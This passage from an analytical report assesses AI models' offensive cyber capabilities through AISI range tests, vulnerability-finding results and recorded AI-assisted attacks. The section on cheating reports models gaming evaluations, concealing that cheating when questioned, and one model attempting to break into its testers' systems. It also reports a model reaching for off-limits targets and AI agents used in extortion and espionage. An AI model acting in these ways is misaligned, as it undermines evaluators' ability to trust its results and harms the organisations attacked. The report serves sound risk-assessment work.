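To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defended systems, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, according to Zorz. Martin Zugec's comparison of a model to a satnav does not fit these runs, because Zero Energy had no standard route for a model to follow. The runs are strong evidence against the claims that a system trained to predict text cannot work out a new attack and that agents inevitably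 lose track of long attacks.

AISI's results also support a judgement OpenAI had already made. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can either find zero-days and write exploits for them in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI sees its results as evidence for the second condition in particular.

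People could disagree about how hardened the target was. The security company Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Companies' defences vary widely, and Zero Energy was probably better protected in some ways than many real networks and worse protected in others.

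### The head start and the missing defenders

AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore much better evidence about lateral movement than about initial access. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

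This offers limited reassurance, because phishing and stolen passwords already give attackers an easy way in. A criminal who could get in that way and leave the rest to a model would have much of the capability that used to require an expert. The chance of success would still depend on how much access the first step provided.

In other respects the range was easier to attack than a well-run company network. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates released since September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real employees or old, forgotten equipment. Zorz notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services. Without them, there were fewer places to search but also fewer ways in, so a real network could be harder or easier to attack.

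Zero Energy probably differs most from a well-protected company in having no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or reset passwords, although it did have automatic protection. How much a team would help depends partly on how long the attack takes. As an illustration, if a team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and stopping the attack, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would finish before being stopped about 1% of the time. The figure would be 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed and 57% at the speed of its fastest run.

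The 10% is invented, and real detection is less even. An attacker who knows people are watching might also work more slowly and quietly. The models in Zero Energy had little reason to do that, so the test doesn't measure how well they would hide. But the calculation shows why a faster attack can be more dangerous than a slower one, even when both succeed every time in a test.

### Safeguards

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running separate filters that detect misuse. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. It offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security specialists.

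Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The Zero Energy results are therefore closer to what someone could do after stealing the model, defeating its protections or abusing approved access than to what a criminal could do with the public product. They also suggest what attackers could do with an open-weight model if one reached the same level.

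The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a version of the same model tuned for security work carried it out. A refusal in one test is therefore poor evidence that the same system will refuse elsewhere.

### Computing budgets

A model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects that the model would have done better with more tokens.

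This makes it harder to compare old models with new ones. AISI gave two of the older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at most 10 million tokens per attempt. The smaller budget may therefore explain some of the gap between them and Mythos Preview, although their abilities differed too. In a later post, AISI reports that raising the limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to improve. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

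The limits are small by the standards of organised crime. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so 100 million tokens would cost about $230 at the same rate. A ransomware group hoping for a large payment could afford hundreds of times as much. It could also improve the software that connects the model to its tools, or have a skilled person steer the attack. According to Thesis9, AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for these reasons.

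### Cheating

Test scores can also be too high when models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. A model might search the internet for the solution, try to extract the flag from the scoring software, or attack the machine it is running on. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

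Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to check the records of each run for cheating, and it treats the rates as minimums because this monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often overall.

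Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not always admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. So people at AISI read the records before it publishes a capability result. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published figures.

Even if that check failed, the main results would probably hold. If Mythos Preview had cheated in 7.8% of its expert-level runs and AISI had wrongly counted every one as a success, its true success rate would be about 65% instead of 73%. It might cheat more often on harder tasks, which would make the correction larger. Cheating has been a more serious problem for other testers. According to AISI, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating significantly affected its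 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheating makes a score less trustworthy, but it can also involve real hacking. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

OpenAI later tested for the same tendency by setting very hard exploit-writing tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

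Testing a model without internet access may understate what it can do, because real attackers can look things up online. But access makes cheating easier and puts outsiders at risk. AISI allowed it in a set of 122 range runs with seven models, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, but did not allow it for Zero Energy.

### People working with and without AI

All these tests measure what a model does by itself. To measure directly how much AI helps people, researchers could give two groups with similar skills the same tasks and ordinary hacking tools, let only one group use AI, and compare the results.

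AISI did not do this with Zero Energy, and Zorz notes that it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The results still give a partial answer. Someone with no hacking skill would almost certainly have failed to break into the network alone, so if they could start the model and leave it to work, their uplift would be nearly as large as the model's own success rate. This assumes that they could get a sufficiently capable model without safeguards and reach the target's network. A skilled team that would have broken in anyway might save only time and money.

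In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, AISI tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The tests imitated people without technical skills, people with them, and organised groups. AISI held longer conversations that followed the stages of a crime, instead of asking one question at a time. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations.

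Law-enforcement experts helped write the guides for scoring the answers. One score measured whether an answer contained material that someone could use directly in a fraud, and 88.5% of answers scored low. The other measured whether an answer gathered information more effectively than a basic web search, and 67.5% scored low. Only about 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking parts got more help than asking openly, though the answers were still mostly of little use.

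The accompanying paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), concludes that the current risks from text-generating models are fairly small. This may be surprising, because even people who doubt AI's value for advanced attacks usually think it helps with deception. The low scores partly reflect refusals, so they measure the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. Larger and newer models did not give systematically more help, which fits that explanation. A fraudster can also choose an uncensored model and keep asking until it produces something useful, so the average answer matters less than the best one available. AISI tested only text, not cloned voices or fake video.

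More importantly for the question of uplift, the study graded answers and did not measure whether fraudsters with AI deceived more victims or stole more money than those without it. Neither this study nor AISI's range tests compared people working with and without AI on an advanced attack.

Such a comparison would be expensive. If 10% of moderately skilled people could complete an attack like The Last Ones with ordinary tools, and AI raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person worked for 20 hours, the trial would take 2,400 hours of skilled labour. By contrast, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. Researchers would also have to finish before a new model made the results out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy,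 but GPT-6 Astra, released only about two months later, solved it in every run it completed.

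## Unknown flaws that AI has found in real software

Finding unknown flaws in real software is a harder test for a model than an exercise, but the results are harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so testers can't tell how many the model missed.

Google reported the first well-known case in November 2024. Its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many phones and browsers use, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams' automated systems searched open-source programs for planted flaws and also found 18 genuine ones. At about the same time, the security company AISLE began running an AI system on real software. Fort's article for AISLE, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports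 that this system found all 12 flaws that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, fixed in one security release.

These early finds did not settle whether AI could also find zero-days in the best-defended products and turn them into attacks.

### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to prove it is exploitable, for example by using it to read or change memory that should be off limits. Against a hardened product, the attacker then usually needs a full exploit chain. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that these later steps worried them most when they tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Headlines about AI and hacking usually give the number of flaws found, which measures only the first step.

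### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could fix their software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out possible mistakes and ran the program to check them. In almost every case, nobody helped it find the flaw after the first request.

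| Software | What the model did | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Found a 27-year-old flaw | Crash a machine repeatedly from a distance |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Found a 16-year-old flaw | Probably little beyond crashing the program |
| A program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate | Found a flaw but could not write a working exploit | Perhaps crash the host machine |
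| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw | Take full control of some servers over the internet, without logging in |
| Linux, over a network | Found flaws but could not exploit any of them | No working attack |
| Linux, from an ordinary account | Combined two to four flaws in nearly a dozen exploits | Take full control of the machine |
| Every major web browser | Found and exploited flaws, in one case combining four | Get past the browser's main protections |

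Even after several thousand scans, the model could not get through Linux's layers of defence from outside. Its successful attacks started from an account on the machine, so an attacker would first need access to an account, for example through a stolen password.

For some of the most serious browser attacks, the model found the flaws and built the first exploits by itself, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend them. In one case, the result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the core of a visitor's operating system.

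The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer figure. It is still far less than the price of browser zero-days, which sell for hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, although a flaw that only crashes machines would probably sell for much less.

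Most attempts fail. When Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, it gained complete control of how the program ran in ten cases. Two earlier Claude models never did. A low success rate matters less when searching for flaws than in a break-in, because someone searching a copy of a program can fail thousands of times without alerting anyone.

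### Firefox and the earlier model

The comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, involves two sets of Firefox figures that measure different things.

According to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the second figure "an extraordinary number". The new model was only part of the reason for the twelvefold increase. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers had also become much better at steering the models, running many copies at once and filtering out bad reports.

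For the other set, which counts exploits, Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting the flaws, but the test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself.

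Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test flaws, because it would rather spend the time fixing more of them. It says a single serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Some reports of sandbox escapes also assumed that the attacker had already taken over the sandboxed process.

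In earlier years, researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox using one approach, so Mozilla changed the browser's design to block it altogether. Mozilla's logs show that the models tried the same approach many times and failed.

Mozilla's evidence is among the more convincing, because its engineers had to understand and fix each flaw. Firefox usually received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. In April 2026 it received 423, most of them for flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

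### Familiar kinds of mistake

Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, similarly writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools find new examples of well-known kinds of error and that curl's developers have not yet seen a new kind.

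This partly supports Martin Zugec's view that models tend towards the usual answer, but a zero-day can be a familiar kind of mistake. Carlini and colleagues point out that most people who find and exploit flaws also reuse known techniques. The FreeBSD flaw was a common type of error that people had overlooked for 17 years, perhaps because everyone assumed someone else had checked that code. A model can check nearly every file, including the ones experts skip.

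### OpenAI's Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. By September 1, it had concluded that the model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach that level. AISI's Zero Energy results relate mainly to one part of OpenAI's threshold, whether a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Searches for flaws in real products relate mainly to the other part, whether a model can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help.

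OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates why zero-days are better evidence than old flaws. In one test, Astra could not exploit the old Chrome flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. While working on Chrome flaws from the summer of 2026, Astra found two zero-days, which it could not have remembered because nobody had published them. In another internal test, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra beat 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol beat one.

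The strongest evidence for the rating comes from two longer assessments. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and permission to run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

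Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit chain that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to write an exploit that raised an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI says Astra used one flaw for this, although it had described a chain of several in an announcement two days earlier. To use the exploit, an attacker would already need an account or a program running on the machine.

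Those times are short compared with the 22 days that specialists in Ablon and Bogart's study took to develop a typical exploit, not counting the time to find the flaw. But elapsed time doesn't measure how much work Astra did. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the browser test, they would have put in about 2,600 hours, more than a person works in a year. Astra may therefore be faster partly because many copies of it can work at once.

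### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup, so not all of the solutions are zero-days.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
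| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included taking control of a widely used database system, which let it run commands on the server, and altering text messages on an up-to-date phone without permission. OpenAI also says Astra found a flaw in a popular cloud database that let anyone read and change data without logging in. Databases are a worrying target because an intruder may be able to steal valuable records without taking over anything else.

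The difficulty labels are a poor guide to what these models find hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, which suggests that they really are harder than the Hard ones, since a model with its 39% success rate on Hard would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. But this doesn't show that Astra can't solve Elite challenges, because even with a 20% chance of solving each one, it would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

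Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, which an attacker needs to do when a security team is watching. Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws did not bring a similar improvement in avoiding detection.

OpenAI's conclusion about hardened targets seems to conflict with Irregular's, since Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" one. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and they have not named the products, so outsiders cannot compare the protections. OpenAI also gave Astra access to the web and let it work on its browser target for 41 hours in total, while Irregular blocked access to the public internet. The browser attack that Irregular describes succeeded with the sandbox switched off, whereas OpenAI's exploit chain escaped the sandbox of the official release.

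The results are compatible if Astra can sometimes break into a hardened product, given enough time and computing power, but cannot yet do so reliably. OpenAI's detailed public evidence covers one browser and one operating system, and it is good evidence that Astra can do such work. But OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the evidence that Astra can do this widely is weaker and rests partly on OpenAI's judgement.

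### False alarms and inflated severity

The best-known criticism of Mythos Preview comes from Stenberg's experience with curl. Someone with access to the model ran it on curl's code and sent the developers a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the developers accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model had been "primarily marketing".

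But Stenberg credited earlier AI tools with leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities. The easier flaws were therefore gone by the time Mythos Preview was run on the code. The curl results are evidence that AI finds real flaws in carefully maintained software, and that Mythos Preview is not hugely better at this than other tools.

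Anthropic (2026) provides a larger sample in its dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, the models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these (about 17%) and judged 94.2% of those they checked to be real. That percentage includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers were unlikely to fix. The unchecked findings may contain more false alarms, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious.

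Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%. A fix is better proof that a flaw is real than a security firm's opinion, and most of the findings don't have that proof yet. Some of the unfixed flaws may still be real, because a fix can take months, especially when volunteers maintain the software.

The models overrate the severity of flaws more often than they report flaws that don't exist. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Agreement was lower in later samples. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed that only 62.4% were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings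 with those of the maintainers, who know best how people use their software. Among the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

In the initial update, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. If maintainers agreed with its ratings about as often as they did in Garrity's sample, they would still consider roughly 3,500 of these flaws serious.

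### Undisclosed details

Outsiders could not check most of this at first. Anthropic said in April that over 99% of the flaws it had found had no patch yet, so it would not describe them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

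Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly solves the problem by publishing a hash of each report, a short code calculated from the text. When Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is the same. This proves that the report existed when Anthropic published the hash, but not that the report is correct. Carlini and colleagues admit that the hidden file could even be empty.

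The objection has weakened over time. By November, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, and anyone could read public records of flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and many other programs. But in September, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger had only 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the mismatch is between Anthropic's own figures.

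Apart from secrecy, selective reporting is a problem because a company can describe its most impressive attacks and leave out the products that withstood attack. The accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI include some failures, such as the unsuccessful network attacks on Linux, but readers can't tell how many other products the companies tried. The figures from the 7,000 starting points and from Irregular's 226 challenges are more useful because they include the unsuccessful attempts.

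Outsiders know least about the flaws AI has found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In April, Mythos Preview found mistakes in several popular cryptography programs that could let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, the companies said they had told the American government about weaknesses found in their research, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge how practical an attack would be until the companies publish more.

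### Whether it takes the best model

Some critics accept the discoveries but doubt that they required Mythos Preview. Fort gave eight small, cheap models the part of FreeBSD's code that contained the 17-year-old flaw, and all eight found it. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, but one small open-weight model worked it out fully.

These models had a great deal of help because Fort had already isolated the right code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they also received hints about what kinds of flaw to look for. When the security company Semgrep gave models the whole OpenBSD file, none produced a completely correct answer. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that Opus 4.6 and one of Google's leading models missed the flaw in all eight of their attempts.

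Small models also raise false alarms. Fort later showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and three of them reported a vulnerability every time. This would be a serious problem in a large program. If 10 of the program's 10,000 functions contained a flaw, a model that found all 10 but also wrongly reported 20% of the safe ones would produce about 2,000 reports, and only 10 would be real.

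A good system around the model can remove many of these mistakes by testing each report. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE scanned an entire codebase with small models and found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who found zero-days in widely used software with Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. AISLE sells a competing product, and its experiments provide much less evidence about building full exploit chains, where it accepts that Mythos Preview stands out.

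This criticism is a reason to doubt Anthropic's marketing, but not a reason to worry less about attacks. For finding flaws, at least, it supports Bruce Schneier's argument that cutting off access to the leading models would not delay attackers for long.

### Reading code and attacking live systems

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports on tests of Mythos Preview by XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for weaknesses in customers' websites. The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the website's source code. It was less impressive at proving that a flaw was exploitable, and it tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice.

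XBOW then found that taking away the model's access to the running website hurt its performance more than taking away the source code did, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. In real companies, many weaknesses come from how people configure or combine programs that are safe on their own, so reading the code may not reveal them. XBOW sells tools for testing live websites, so it benefits from Ziegler's conclusion. Still, the conclusion is consistent with Mythos Preview's record of thousands of reported flaws but far fewer full attacks.

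Cost is another limit. Ziegler found that, for the same money, giving a cheaper model more time could work better than using a more expensive one. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that using the model continuously could cost $500,000 a year per employee, and reports that its output still needed heavy checking. That is a lot for a company that wants to check all its code every day, but a criminal group looking for one good exploit has much less work to do.

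### A beginner's discovery

In most of these cases, experts chose the targets and built the systems, so the cases don't show how much AI helps someone with little skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But those engineers had technical jobs and used a model that was not available to the public.

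*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a software flaw. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for websites, with more than 40,000 active installations. Finding, testing and reporting it took six hours, and a security company confirmed it within a day. One of the models had suggested what sort of software to search, which helped Otto avoid both abandoned programs and heavily studied ones where a beginner would probably fail.

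This is a single case, and people who spend six hours finding nothing rarely write articles about it, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. The flaw was far less serious than a browser zero-day. Otto doubted that it would become another PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that led to emergency fixes in October 2026. To use it, an attacker would have to trick a website's logged-in administrator, so a beginner who had found the flaw with AI would still need social engineering.

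## Recorded attacks in which AI was used

Most people who have published flaws they found with AI wanted them fixed. Outsiders learn how criminals and spies use AI mainly from AI companies, which can read their users' requests, and from security firms, which study the traces intruders leave.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

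Claude looked for ways into the victims' networks, collected passwords, moved through the networks and copied files, including patients' details, bank account numbers and export-controlled documents. It analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied instructions and preferred methods, and directed the operation throughout.

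Anthropic mentions no zero-day. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, the kind of easy work that sceptics expected AI to speed up. It also helped with lateral movement, although NCSC had forecast in January 2024 that AI would give attackers minimal or no help with this up to 2025.

The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. Anthropic doesn't say how many victims paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 0.002% of the roughly $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues think cybercrime costs each year. Victims also have to investigate and repair their systems, and patients cannot make leaked records private again. The case matters mainly because it shows how much one person could attempt in a month.

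Anthropic's next major case involved spies with far more resources. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

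Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attack. People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the task. They also decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the systems behind it. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack, not including the time it took to build the system that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results.

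Anthropic doesn't say whether the flaws were already known. Claude found at least one of them and wrote an exploit for it, so the campaign went beyond phishing or scanning. But the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools and did little advanced exploit development. The campaign is good evidence that attackers had begun using AI inside victims' networks, but not that they could use it to break into hardened systems.

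The intruders stole login details and company secrets, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic does not estimate the financial damage, which would be hard to do because companies still have the information that was copied. A well-funded state group might also have broken into some of these targets without AI, but Claude clearly allowed this one to attack many organisations at once with very few people.

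### The JadePuffer ransomware case

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer. The attack began in late June with a known, critical flaw in a server running Langflow, a free program for building AI applications, according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). Paganini (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the AI agent then collected passwords, moved to a separate production system, encrypted a database and destroyed data.

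Other accounts describe the operation as less automatic. CyberScoop notes that the agent did not carry out every step. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel points out that a person was still directing the model (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The accounts may not conflict much, because an agent can work alone for hours after someone picks a target and starts the agent.

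Walton also thought the operator looked unskilled. The attacker had not kept the keys needed to decrypt the data, so payment would not have recovered it. Forkast reports that the Bitcoin address in the ransom note was a sample address from a manual for software developers, so the victim could not have paid. Sysdig thinks the model probably reproduced the address from its training text, although the operator may have put it there as a placeholder.

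The attack failed as a business, which fits Martin Zugec's argument that ransomware needs to be reliable to make money. But it still encrypted the victim's database, so an AI system too unreliable to earn its user anything can still do damage. That matters most with attackers who are careless, or who want to destroy things and don't care about being paid.

The same attacker later used the same exposed system to launch a second kind of ransomware, aimed at AI models. The system had evidently stayed open to attack, so it was far from hardened.

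### Larger thefts in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes some of the biggest thefts in which investigators have documented AI's role.

One group, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also revised the group's malware when security products detected it, while people mainly refined the instructions for this automated work.

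The group got in mostly through phishing and stolen passwords. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

The report's other main case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about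 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

The affiliates got into many victims' systems with exposed login details or keys. At least one break-in used a flaw in a software company's product, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the company already knew about the flaw.

The harm in these cases is serious, but AI did not cause all of it. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were already searching the internet for ways into companies and selling what they stole. It argues that AI has made this crime larger and more severe, and gives examples of how fast the attacks were. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't show how long the same people would have taken without AI, or how many of the thefts they would have managed anyway.

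Anthropic considers AI-written exploits a danger, but thinks the greater risk is that AI lets attackers work faster and hit more targets with fewer people throughout an attack. This is close to the argument that exploits are not the bottleneck. Jiwon Lim of CSIS expected moderately skilled groups to benefit most, whereas Anthropic describes individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

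The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos or Fable. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what similar groups could do with a model as strong as the ones that solved Zero Energy.

### Exploits that attackers made with AI

Anthropic's September report also covers an exploit-making operation run by Chinese undergraduates, according to CyberScoop. But Google reported the best-documented case of criminals using AI to make a zero-day exploit.

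In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google, which reported no victims, worked with the program's maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it started.

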